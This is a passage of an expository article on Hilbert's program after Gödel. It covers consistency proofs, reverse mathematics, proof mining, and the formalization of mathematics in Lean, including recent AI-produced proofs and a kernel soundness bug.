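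Hilbert published a new rule of inference in 1931. If finitary reasoning shows that A(n) is correct for any given number n, the rule allows "for all n, A(n)" as a starting point for derivations. No machine can recognise every case in which such reasoning exists, so a system with this rule does not meet the hypotheses of Gödel's theorems. But the rule does not supply a consistency proof, because applying it to consistency first requires a finitary argument that no number codes a contradiction, which Hilbert lacked.

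Hilbert and Bernays's *Grundlagen der Mathematik* ("Foundations of Mathematics") appeared in two volumes, in 1934 and 1939. In the preface to the first, Hilbert denied that Gödel had shown his proof theory to be unworkable, and wrote that further consistency proofs would need a sharper use of the finitary standpoint. Bernays, who prepared both volumes alone, and Gerhard Gentzen looked for ways to extend that standpoint. In 1936, Gentzen proved PA consistent using a principle that PA cannot prove. The 1939 volume, published under both Hilbert's and Bernays's names, gave the first detailed proof of Gödel's second theorem, which Gödel had only sketched.

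By then Gödel's reservation of 1931 had few supporters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone has accepted since about 1934 that PA can reproduce the methods that Hilbert's group had used as finitary. Gödel himself was informally convinced by 1933 that his theorems refuted the program, according to the encyclopedia's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert's Program?* In a note of 1963, he credited Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure with showing that the theorems apply to every formal system.

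However, *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) reports that Gödel later, in the early 1970s, told the logician Gerald Sacks that the program was "very much alive". This is a recollection of a private conversation, so it is weaker evidence than the signed note. The two are also compatible if Gödel meant a program with broader methods than Hilbert's, since he had proposed such an extension in 1958.

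### Detlefsen's instrumentalist defence

The philosopher Michael Detlefsen defended Hilbert's program in several works from 1979 onwards, especially a 1986 book. He treated ideal mathematics as an instrument for reaching real statements. On this view, the instrument has to be reliable, but it does not have to be limited to what finitary reasoning could prove on its own.

Detlefsen can therefore reply to Smoryński that T may prove real statements that S cannot, provided none of them conflicts with S. This reply only partly fits Hilbert's own views. Hilbert at first asked only for consistency, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the later 1920s he made conservativity over real mathematics the ultimate justification of the ideal part. He counted a statement as real only if a calculation could settle it, which excludes Smoryński's general statement, yet in 1928 he also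 expected a consistency proof to yield finitary proofs of general statements. The reply also makes the case against Hilbert's program depend entirely on the second theorem. Showing that T never proves a false real statement includes showing that T never proves 0 = 1, so Detlefsen's version of the program still needs a finitary consistency proof.

Detlefsen responds that the second theorem concerns only one formula. Other formulas may express F's consistency equally well, and F can derive some of them. He particularly doubts the third derivability condition and asks why a formula must satisfy it to count as expressing provability.

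One can easily write a "consistency" formula that F proves. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a deliberately crude example, which redefines "provable" as "provable and different from 0 = 1". F can then immediately derive that 0 = 1 is not provable in the new sense, but this gives no information about F. Rosser's subtler definition counts a derivation of a statement only if no derivation of its negation has a smaller code. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, points out that even Robinson arithmetic can prove many inconsistent systems consistent in Rosser's sense. This happens whenever a system's first derivation of 0 ≠ 1 comes before its first derivation of 0 = 1.

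These examples show that proving a formula with "consistency" in its name is not enough, though they do not prove that every alternative formula is defective. Hilbert wanted to know that nobody would ever derive a contradiction, but Rosser's formula can be true even of an inconsistent system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Hilbert would probably not have accepted the unusual notions of provability that these formulas require.

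Detlefsen also argues that a version of Hilbert's 1931 rule is finitary even though no formal system captures it. The second theorem would not apply to it, but as with Hilbert's proposal, somebody still has to find the finitary argument that covers every case.

### Artemov's series of instances

The logician Sergei Artemov keeps the standard notion of provability but objects to the "for all" in Con(PA). In *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), he claimed to give a proof of PA's consistency that PA itself can formalize, and his 2026 paper defends the claim more fully.

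Artemov starts from Hilbert's view that a general finitary statement has content only when somebody produces a particular number. He therefore treats consistency as a series of statements C(0), C(1), C(2), ..., where C(n) is "n is not the code of a derivation of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, it can prove each of these by calculation. Con(PA) combines them all into a single formula, which is stronger within PA. The axioms of PA hold for the ordinary whole numbers, but also for structures with extra elements larger than all of these. In some of these structures Con(PA) is false, because an extra element behaves like the code of a derivation of 0 = 1. No actual derivation corresponds to that element, so Artemov considers it irrelevant to whether PA is consistent.

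He then defines what it means to prove a whole series. A selector proof consists of a computable function s and an ordinary PA proof that, for every n, s(n) is a derivation of C(n). Artemov's function works as follows:

1. Given a derivation d, find an upper limit on the complexity of the formulas in it.
2. Write down a definition of truth for formulas up to that limit. PA can define truth for each level of complexity, although by a theorem of Tarski's it cannot define truth for all its formulas at once.
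3. Prove that the axioms in d are true in this sense and that the rules of inference preserve truth.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true, d does not end in 0 = 1.

This is sound mathematics and does not contradict Gödel. The dispute is over whether it counts as a consistency proof. Chow (2019) replied in *Forward* within weeks of the first paper that logicians had long known similar results, for example that set theory proves the consistency of any finite list of its own axioms. He admitted that he had not worked through the details.

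Heck raised the more damaging objection that having a proof of every instance does not distinguish consistent systems from inconsistent ones. Let T be any system with basic arithmetic, even an inconsistent one such as PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. If n is not the code of a derivation of 0 = 1 in T, T can prove this by calculation, so it derives C(n). If n is the code of such a derivation, T is inconsistent and derives everything, including C(n). So T derives C(n) for every n, and a weak system can prove that it does. Grobner turns the same reasoning into an explicit selector.

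Artemov answered that Heck had attacked a notion the 2019 paper rejects. His proposal requires the selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument, as his own does, and excludes "gerrymandered" selectors that exploit the inconsistent case. Heck replied that the paper's proof is just an informal version of the statement Artemov says he rejects. In the 2026 paper, Artemov accepts that his filter depends on informal judgement, but argues that the usual reading of Gödel does too, because someone has to judge that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's formula does not.

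That parallel is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who doubts PA. PA proves that it has a derivation of C(n) for every n. To conclude that C(n) is true for every n, one must trust that what PA derives is true, and PA cannot prove this about itself. The argument about truth levels is convincing to someone who already accepts PA's axioms, including induction for formulas of any complexity, but such a person didn't need a consistency proof. The complaint about extra elements also applies to every general theorem in PA. The formula for a + b = b + a covers the extra elements too, and nobody thinks it fails to express the ordinary law of addition.

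Grobner's more modest conclusion seems right. A single procedure can refute each alleged contradiction by identifying the axioms it uses and proving those axioms consistent. Gödel's theorem allows this in both PA and set theory, but rules out combining the results into the single statement Con(F).

Even on Artemov's terms, selector proofs in PA would not justify analysis and set theory by elementary reasoning, as Hilbert wanted. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of any system that includes both PA and Con(PA). This rules out analysis and set theory, since both prove Con(PA). *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby 2025) shows that PA does have selector proofs of consistency for some systems slightly stronger than itself.

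### How often incompleteness affects ordinary mathematics

In 1977, Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found a fairly natural statement about finite sets that PA cannot prove if PA is consistent. Until then, mathematicians could hope that incompleteness affected only artificial examples like Gödel's sentence G, which nobody would study for its own sake.

Their statement strengthens a theorem of Frank Ramsey's. In its simplest familiar case, any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other. The general theorem is about colouring the k-member subsets of {1, 2, ..., N} with c colours. For any k, c and m, if N is large enough, then for every such colouring there is a set H of at least m of these numbers whose k-member subsets all have the same colour. The six people are the case k = 2, c = 2, m = 3 and N = 6. PA can prove Ramsey's theorem.

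Paris and Harrington added one condition, that H must have at least as many members as its smallest member. The set {3, 8, 20} qualifies because it has three members and the smallest is 3, but {4, 8, 20} does not. The stronger statement is true, and infinite sets give a short proof:

1. Suppose that for some k, c and m, no N is large enough. Then every N has a bad colouring, one with no suitable H.
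2. Restricting a bad colouring to a smaller N leaves a bad colouring. Since each N has only finitely many colourings, we can fit bad ones together into a single colouring of the k-member subsets of all the whole numbers.
3. Ramsey's theorem for infinite sets gives an infinite set whose k-member subsets all have the same colour. Let s be its smallest member.
4. Take the first s members of this set, or the first m if m is larger. They form a suitable H, which contradicts step 2.

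Paris and Harrington showed, by reasoning that PA can reproduce, that their statement implies Con(PA). If PA could prove the statement, it could therefore prove its own consistency, which the second theorem rules out. PA also cannot prove the statement because, as k, c and m increase, the smallest suitable N grows faster than any function that PA can prove always has a value. PA can still prove the statement for any particular k, c and m, since a finite check of all the colourings is enough.

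Hilbert had expected ideal methods to shorten proofs of facts about finite objects, but here they prove a fact that PA cannot prove at all. The statement is not quite the kind his justification covered, because it claims that a number N exists, but it implies Con(PA), which is of that kind.

Logicians have since found other examples. PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem, which concerns sequences of whole numbers that grow enormously before falling to zero. Even some much stronger systems cannot prove Kruskal's theorem about tree diagrams. The usual axioms of set theory prove both theorems, as well as Paris and Harrington's. But they cannot settle Cantor's continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the whole numbers but smaller than the real numbers. Gödel showed in 1940 that the axioms cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Neither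 used the incompleteness theorems. Such gaps are common in questions about arbitrary infinite sets but rare in number theory and most of analysis, and 46 years passed between Gödel's incompleteness paper and Paris and Harrington's example.

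## Partial versions of Hilbert's program that succeeded

Gödel's second theorem rules out any consistency proof for PA that can be carried out within PA. Logicians could still look for a proof that uses a principle outside PA, or they could use finitary reasoning to justify only part of infinitary mathematics. Both approaches produced lasting results, and mathematicians now use some of the tools developed for them in work unrelated to consistency.

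### Gentzen's consistency proof

Gentzen's 1936 proof assigns an ordinal to each derivation. The ordinals extend the whole numbers. The ordinal ω (omega) comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The ordinal ε₀ (epsilon-zero), which is unrelated to Hilbert's symbol ε, is the first one larger than every such tower of ω's.

Each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite name, such as ω²·3 + ω·5 + 7, so we can work with these ordinals without believing in infinite objects. A program can compare two names much as we compare 357 with 349, by finding the first place where they differ. So ω²·3 + ω·5 + 7 is larger than ω²·3 + ω·4 + 9000. The exponents can themselves be ordinals of this kind. The pairs of whole numbers that illustrated the weights in epsilon substitution correspond to the ordinals below ω². For example, (2, 1) corresponds to ω·2 + 1. Like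 a descending series of pairs, a descending series of ordinals has to end.

Gentzen gave every derivation in PA an ordinal below ε₀. He also defined reduction steps, which simplify a derivation of a contradiction without changing its last line. One kind removes induction. Suppose a derivation proves by induction that every number has property A, but later uses only A(3). The reduced derivation goes from A(0) to A(1), A(2) and A(3) by repeating the same argument three times. It may have more lines, but its ordinal is smaller. If the repeated argument has ordinal ω, for instance, the induction has ordinal ω², which is larger than ω·3 for three copies, or ω·n for any finite number n of copies.

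Another kind of step replaces a general lemma with the particular cases the derivation needs. If "all" and "there is" are nested inside the lemma, this can produce copies of copies, and each further level of nesting can add another exponent to the ordinal. Nesting in PA has no limit, so no fixed tower of ω's is high enough for all its derivations, which is why Gentzen needed ε₀.

The consistency of PA then follows:

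1. Suppose PA derives 0 = 1. The derivation has an ordinal below ε₀.
2. If it uses induction or general lemmas, a reduction step gives another derivation of 0 = 1 with a smaller ordinal.
3. Ordinals below ε₀ cannot go on falling for ever. After finitely many steps, we therefore reach a derivation of 0 = 1 that uses neither.
4. That derivation contains only calculations with particular numbers, so Hilbert's argument of 1921–22 shows that it cannot end in 0 = 1.

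Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) is enough for everything except step 3, which needs transfinite induction up to ε₀, though only for properties that a calculation can check. Gentzen showed in 1943 that PA proves transfinite induction up to each ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself.

The obvious objection to Gentzen's proof is that its assumption is no safer than its conclusion. Anyone who accepts PRA but doubts that PA is consistent must also doubt transfinite induction up to ε₀, because PRA and this induction together imply that PA is consistent. Weyl remarked in 1946 that Gentzen had overstepped Hilbert's limits by treating reasoning about Cantor's infinite ordinals as evident. The logician Stephen Kleene wrote in 1952 that whether the proof secured arithmetic was a matter for individual judgement.

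Gentzen's defenders reply that there are reasons to believe the principle that do not depend on PA. The principle covers only one explicit ordering of finite expressions and properties that anyone can check, while PA allows induction for statements with any number of nested quantifiers. Gentzen called the principle "indisputable". This reply somewhat reassures someone who finds the ordering clear but distrusts such statements. It does not help a strict finitist, and Bernays concluded that consistency proofs should be required to be constructive rather than finitary.

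Logicians have used Gentzen's proof more to measure exactly how far beyond finitary reasoning one has to go to prove PA consistent than to reassure themselves that it is. Ackermann used ε₀ in 1940 to give a correct consistency proof for arithmetic by epsilon substitution, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris used Gentzen's work to show that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Others have found the corresponding ordinals for much stronger systems, including substantial parts of analysis. But Zach reports that the logician Solomon Feferman complained in 1988 that the more complicated these ordinals become, the less such a consistency proof means to anyone outside the field.

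### Gödel's *Dialectica* interpretation

Gödel lectured in 1941 on a different consistency proof, which uses computable functions instead of ordinals, and published it in the journal *Dialectica* in 1958. The functions can take whole numbers or other functions as inputs, and Gödel's theory of them, called T, doesn't use "there is". He translated each statement of arithmetic into the form "there is an x such that, for all y, R(x, y)", where x and y may be functions and we can check R by calculation. If arithmetic proves the statement, T proves R(Q, y) for a particular Q, which we can extract from the proof. For the theorem that there is always a larger prime, Q is a function that takes a number and computes a larger prime. A derivation of 0 = 1 in PA would give one in T, so PA is consistent if T is.

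Mackereth (2024), in *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation*, argues that the consistency of Gödel's system T is no more certain than that of Peano arithmetic. In his view, Gödel's real achievement was to give the theorems of classical arithmetic a constructive meaning. Brouwer had objected in 1925 that an incorrect theory remains incorrect even if no contradiction refutes it. A consistency proof alone doesn't answer Brouwer's objection, but the *Dialectica* interpretation gives constructivists a statement they can accept in place of each theorem, even when the original proof showed that an object exists without showing how to find it.

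### How much mathematics reduces to finitary reasoning

Kreisel and Feferman developed relativized Hilbert programs, in which the goal is to reduce a part of infinitary mathematics to a more restricted system. A reduction is a mechanical procedure that turns any proof of a statement from some agreed class in the stronger system into a proof of the same statement in the weaker one. The weaker system must also be able to prove that the procedure works. Feferman, for example, reduced a system that contains much of the mathematics used in science to PA. This reduction would satisfy someone who accepts the whole numbers as a completed collection but distrusts arbitrary sets of them.

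Hilbert wanted to reduce mathematics to finitary reasoning. In *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program*, Simpson (1988) asked how much of it can be reduced this way. He accepted Tait's view that finitary reasoning is what PRA can prove. For the infinitary side he used WKL₀, a system for whole numbers and sets of whole numbers that the logician Harvey Friedman had introduced in the 1970s. WKL₀ includes PRA, allows only a restricted form of induction, and has one strongly infinitary axiom, weak König's lemma.

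The lemma is about trees of finite rows of 0s and 1s, where a tree that contains a row also contains every beginning of it. It states that a tree with infinitely many rows has an infinite path, which is an infinite row whose beginnings are all in the tree. The usual argument builds the path one digit at a time. Infinitely many rows in the tree start with 0 or infinitely many start with 1, so we choose a digit that starts infinitely many rows, then choose the next digit in the same way from among those rows. In general, we can't find the right digit by a finite search. *From foundations to applications* (Eastaugh, 2026) cites a tree constructed by Kleene that a program can list, although no program can compute an infinite path through it.

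Friedman proved that WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", where R is a relation we can check by calculation. His theorem covers existence claims, which Hilbert's 1928 argument did not, and the proof in PRA supplies a function that computes y from x. Friedman's own proof used infinite models, but Sieg later found a procedure that converts WKL₀ proofs of these statements into PRA proofs, and PRA can prove that the procedure works. *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (Eastaugh 2018) explains that a finitist needs this second proof because relying on Friedman's would mean trusting infinitary reasoning to show that such reasoning is harmless.

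WKL₀ proves many of the central theorems of analysis and algebra, including the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, the existence of local solutions to ordinary differential equations, and the Hahn–Banach theorem for separable spaces, a basic tool of functional analysis. It also allows contour integration, a technique from complex analysis that number theorists often use. If they use this technique within WKL₀ to prove a statement of Friedman's form, PRA can prove the statement too. Simpson estimated that "at least 85% of existing mathematics" fits into WKL₀ or other systems that are conservative over PRA in the same way, but he excluded highly set-theoretical topics and gave no count to support the figure.

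Reverse mathematics, which Friedman started and Simpson did much to develop, shows the limits of this part of mathematics. Its practitioners derive an axiom from a theorem in a weak base system that can prove neither, which shows that the theorem requires the axiom. The textbook proof that differential equations have local solutions uses the Ascoli lemma, which implies the main axiom of ACA₀, a system too strong to reduce to PRA. Simpson tried to derive the same axiom from the existence of solutions and failed. He then found a harder proof in WKL₀ and showed that the theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which states that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence, is equivalent to the main axiom of ACA₀, so it has no finitary reduction.

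Critics doubt that this was Hilbert's aim. Sieg has suggested that Simpson's project is closer to the views of Leopold Kronecker, a nineteenth-century mathematician who accepted only what one could construct from whole numbers. Hilbert also wanted to settle the foundations of mathematics once and for all, whereas Simpson has to re-prove theorems in a suitable system, sometimes by a harder route. Simpson conceded that his procedure lacks the "grand sweep" of Hilbert's, but blamed this partly on Gödel's theorem. He also granted that a reduction does not increase confidence that an infinitary proof is formally correct. Its purpose is to show that the proof's finitary conclusions are true.

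In 2010 the philosopher John Burgess questioned what a finitist learns from the conservation theorem. He objected that nobody can establish from within the finitary standpoint that everything PRA proves is finitary, so a finitist would have to check the axioms used in each converted proof. He suggested restricting induction further, which gives a system that reduces to a theory well inside PRA. Finitists can recognise all of that theory as acceptable, and they keep many but not all of the theorems of WKL₀.

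Hilbert also expected ideal statements to shorten proofs. Zach describes a 2005 result by Patrick Caldon and Aleksandar Ignjatović that only partly supports this expectation. The restricted induction in WKL₀ makes some proofs enormously shorter than they are in PRA, but adding infinite sets and weak König's lemma does not shorten proofs significantly further. The result concerns only the length of fully formal proofs, so a mathematician might still find an infinitary proof much easier to discover.

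A recent theorem shows why the method of proof matters. *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (Pakhomov, 2026) adds to WKL₀ a principle that even much more powerful systems cannot prove. For any given formula, the principle provides countable collections of sets in which the formula has the same truth value as it has among all sets. Pakhomov, who worked extensively with Anthropic's AI model Fable 5, proved that the enlarged system is still conservative over PRA for statements of Friedman's form. But the proof uses an uncountable tower of models, and its known formalization assumes a form of consistency for full second-order arithmetic, the system that Simpson took to represent infinitary mathematics. Until someone finds a finitary proof, a finitist has no reason to rely on the result.

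### Ramsey's theorem for pairs

The infinite form of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colours, known as Ramsey's theorem for pairs, also has a finitary reduction. Friedman's result does not cover this theorem, because WKL₀ cannot prove it. The theorem does not imply weak König's lemma either. Patey and Yokoyama (2016) proved in *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors* that WKL₀ remains conservative over PRA for statements of Friedman's form even when Ramsey's theorem for pairs is added as an axiom. The reduction cannot extend to triples, because the corresponding theorem is equivalent to the axiom of ACA₀.

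Computer scientists use Ramsey's theorem for pairs to prove that programs stop. For example, suppose a program keeps two whole numbers, x and y, and each step either lowers x and sets y to anything, or lowers y and leaves x alone. Between any two moments, either x has fallen, and we colour the pair of moments red, or x is the same and y has fallen, and we colour the pair blue. If the program ran for ever, then by Ramsey's theorem there would be infinitely many moments whose pairs all had the same colour, and either x or y would fall for ever along them. A whole number can't fall for ever, so the program stops. Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko turned this kind of argument into a general method, which several automatic tools use. Patey and Yokoyama point out that the logical strength of Ramsey's theorem limits how long a program can run if it is proved to stop in this way.

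In 2026, Hank Hwang proved that Ramsey's theorem for pairs and a simple principle have the same consequences about whole numbers when each is added to the usual base system of reverse mathematics. The principle is roughly that finitely many finite sets have a finite union. Patey (2026), in *The first-order part of the Ordered Variable Word theorem*, extended this pattern to a theorem about infinite trees that branch in two at every point, which states that if we colour the points with finitely many colours, the tree contains a copy of itself in a single colour. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, proved a core lemma, and Patey rewrote the proof for clarity.

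### Numerical bounds from non-constructive proofs

In the 1950s, Kreisel shifted the question from whether infinitary proofs are safe to what more we know when someone has proved a theorem by restricted means than when we know only that it is true. One answer is that the proof may contain numerical information that its author never stated.

A standard theorem states that a sequence of real numbers between 0 and 1 converges if it never rises. This means that, from some point on, its terms all stay within 1/10 of each other. The usual proof takes the largest number L that no term falls below. Some term is less than 1/10 above L, and all later terms lie between that term and L. This proves that such a point exists but gives no way to find it.

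No general method can compute a point after which a convergent sequence stays within 1/10 of its limit. Any program defines such a sequence, whose nth term is 1 if the program is still running after n steps and 0 if it has stopped. If we could compute the point for this sequence, we could run the program up to it and learn whether the program ever stops. Turing proved that no general method can determine this.

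We can compute something slightly weaker. Instead of asking the sequence to stay steady for ever, we ask for a number n such that it stays steady from term n to term 2n + 1. Consider the ten stretches

0 to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 7, 7 to 15, ..., 255 to 511, 511 to 1023.

If the sequence fell by more than 1/10 in every stretch, it would fall by more than 1 in total, which is impossible because it stays between 0 and 1. So at least one stretch is steady, and n is at most 511. The same bound holds for every such sequence, even one that nobody can compute.

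Any other rule for the length of the stretch would also work. To find a steady stretch from n to g(n), where g(n) is larger than n, we start at 0 and apply g repeatedly, and one of the first ten stretches must be steady. Kreisel's no-counterexample interpretation of 1951 treats theorems in this way. A counterexample to the claim that the sequence settles would be a rule that gives, for every n, a later stretch in which the sequence moves by more than 1/10. The bound of ten stretches shows that no such rule exists. Mathematicians now call this kind of bound a rate of metastability.

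In this example we can find the bound by inspection, but most proofs in analysis are too complicated for that. Since the 1990s, Ulrich Kohlenbach and others have used refined versions of the *Dialectica* interpretation to find bounds in such proofs, which is called proof mining. It has been especially productive in nonlinear analysis and optimization, where mathematicians want to know how quickly a procedure approaches a solution. The results usually appear as ordinary mathematics, so readers can check a bound without knowing any logic, even when *Dialectica* guided the search for it.

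Much of the recent work concerns random processes. *A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory* (2026) describes bounds of this kind for laws of large numbers, which concern long-run averages of random quantities, and for martingales, which model fair games. *Convergence guarantees for stochastic algorithms solving non-unique problems in metric spaces* (2026) applies proof mining to algorithms that use randomness to solve problems that may have several solutions. Computable rates of convergence do not always exist in this setting either. *Effective rates for continuous-time quasi-Fejér monotone dynamical systems* (2026) analyses a method but obtains only a rate of metastability for one of the error terms, which gives a structural reason why nobody had published a rate of convergence for that method in general.

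## Writing mathematics in formal languages, from Principia to Lean

Hilbert planned to write mathematics in formal systems and then prove those systems consistent. Gödel's theorems don't prevent the first step. Formalizing an existing proof requires a language that can express it, strong enough axioms and a lot of patience, but not a complete system or a finitary consistency proof. Whitehead and Russell made a serious start before the First World War, but formalization took about another century to become practical.

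### *Principia Mathematica*

Whitehead and Russell published the three volumes of *Principia Mathematica* between 1910 and 1913. They wanted to derive mathematics from logic, as Frege had tried to do, without the paradox that ruined his system. They sorted objects into types, with individuals at the bottom, sets of individuals above them, then sets of those sets, and so on. A set can contain only objects of the type just below its own, so nobody can write down the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. On this basis they developed the theory of finite and infinite numbers and of the real numbers.

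Progress was very slow. The theorem from which 1 + 1 = 2 follows is on page 379 of the first volume, but the proof is completed only in the second, where addition is defined. A planned fourth volume on geometry never appeared. Whitehead and Russell also had to assume things that did not look like logic. Their full theory of types restricted definitions that refer to a collection containing the thing defined, and analysis depends on such definitions. To make up for this, they added the axiom of reducibility, which states roughly that any property whose definition is restricted applies to exactly the same things as some property whose definition is permitted. Many logicians saw no reason to believe this except that analysis needed it.

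Logicians studied *Principia* closely, but hardly any mathematicians wrote proofs in its notation. A formal proof was many times longer than an ordinary one and harder to read, and it supported a result that readers already believed. No machine could have checked such a proof either. Gödel complained in 1944 that Whitehead and Russell had never stated the syntax of their language precisely.

### The QED Manifesto

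By the 1990s several computer programs could check formal proofs. In 1994 an anonymous group in which the computer scientist Bob Boyer was prominent published the QED Manifesto, which called for a single system that would hold most of mathematics with machine-checked proofs. The manifesto, reproduced in nLab's *The QED Project*, opens with Gödel's 1931 remark that mathematicians had already formalized "large tracts" of their subject. The project seems to have died out around 1996.

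In *The QED manifesto revisited* (2007), Wiedijk asked what had gone wrong with the QED project. His main answer was that very few people were working on formalization, because it had no "killer application". Months of work produced files with no further use, and the ordinary version of the proof had already convinced everyone. Formal proofs also looked like program code, which most mathematicians do not enjoy reading. And nobody had worked out how to keep a library organized when many people contributed to it, so the tidy libraries were mostly one person's work. In *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, Wiedijk had estimated that covering the basics would take about 140 person-years.

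Wiedijk did find technical faults. None of the leading systems could express well all four of the ordinary statements he chose from calculus, algebra, category theory and set theory. But a better design could fix these faults, and the existing systems had between them already checked 77 of a list of 100 well-known theorems. No theorem ruled out QED. The obstacles were mainly institutional, and Wiedijk expected mathematicians to overcome them sooner than most people thought.

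### How a proof assistant works

Lean, the proof assistant most used for new mathematics, began in 2013 as a Microsoft project by Leonardo de Moura for proving programs correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Here is a short proof in Lean that 0 + n = n for every whole number n. Lean defines addition so that n + 0 = n is immediate, but 0 + n = n needs induction:

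```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

The first line states the theorem, and the rest gives instructions for proving it. When n is 0, `rfl` confirms that both sides compute to the same number. In the step from k to k + 1, `ih` is the assumption that 0 + k = k. The last line regroups 0 + (k + 1) as (0 + k) + 1, then replaces 0 + k with k.

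Lean expands these instructions into a complete derivation in which every step applies a rule of its logic. The software that does this is large, but nobody has to trust it, because a much smaller trusted program, the kernel, checks each step of the finished derivation. An AI model can write the instructions, and any part of the search can make mistakes or fail to find an answer. Some failures are unavoidable, since Church and Turing proved that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement is provable. If the kernel is sound, mistakes in the search may waste time, but they won't cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

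In July 2026 the kernel turned out to be unsound. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions. An independent kernel, nanoda, did check that part, but Kumar's proof also passed a version of nanoda that had a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a proof of "false" that used the bug in Lean's kernel.

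The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson drew a harsher conclusion in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He argues that storing whole derivations so that a second program can recheck them is a burden with little benefit, and says he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the first had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, describes such cases. An AI cybersecurity system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

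By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. The proof is still useful because the July errors were programming mistakes, not contradictions in the logic.

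Mathlib, Lean's shared library, had 2.5 million lines in October 2026, and the program con-leche can check all of it in about 100 seconds. Once a definition is in the library, anyone can reuse it instead of writing it again. Volunteers write the definitions and theorems and other volunteers review them, which largely solves Wiedijk's problem of keeping a library well organized when many people contribute to it.

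Major results still took people years. Thomas Hales started formalizing his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 2003. He and 21 coauthors finished in 2014, using two proof assistants older than Lean. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, in Lean, was quicker. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking a difficult proof about which he had small doubts. A team led by Johan Commelin finished in July 2022, and Lean's developers (2026) report that the proof needed only minor corrections.

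### How AI changed the cost

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* in November 2025, learned to write Lean proofs by attempting to prove tens of millions of formal statements. Lean's kernel, which accepts or rejects each proof, supplied the reward. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while contestants have a few hours.

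In August 2026, Claude formalized the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had started a community project to do the same in 2024, and its members expected it to take years. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the result is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and Claude generated about six billion output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to produce it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only mathematics people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the goal. But Claude built on Mathlib and on Buzzard's project, whose opening plan it followed.

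The early attempts failed because dozens of AI agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The successful run used a platform that mapped which statements depended on which others. Agents also checked whether statements were true before others tried to prove them, and caught several false ones. Wiedijk had seen the same difficulty in organising many human contributors, but the AI agents overcame it in days.

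Unlike Fermat's last theorem, the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was still unproved when an AI system took it on. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed it in the late 2000s. It is a statement about polynomials, and implies that for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer cannot manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof, which it had found some weeks earlier with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, had not yet understood the proof but said he believed it because Lean had certified it and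 human experts had gone through it and understood it.

Two weeks after PSI's announcement, Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Lean proof has 17.4 million lines. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted that several AI results without a Lean certificate had been retracted, but none with one had been yet. He also expected mathematicians to need years to extract understandable ideas from a proof of that size.

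AI has in effect supplied the killer application that Wiedijk could not find. Formalizing a proof written by people confirmed what experts already believed, but when an AI system produces hundreds of proofs that no human has read, the kernel may be the only thing that has checked them. Mathematicians now also use Lean to establish who proved something first, and Computational Complexity mentions that Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not finished checking it.

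### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. Whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean is a separate matter, and here formalized mathematics runs into a conceptual limit. The Goldbach conjecture claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated it in Lean and then proved the misstatement:

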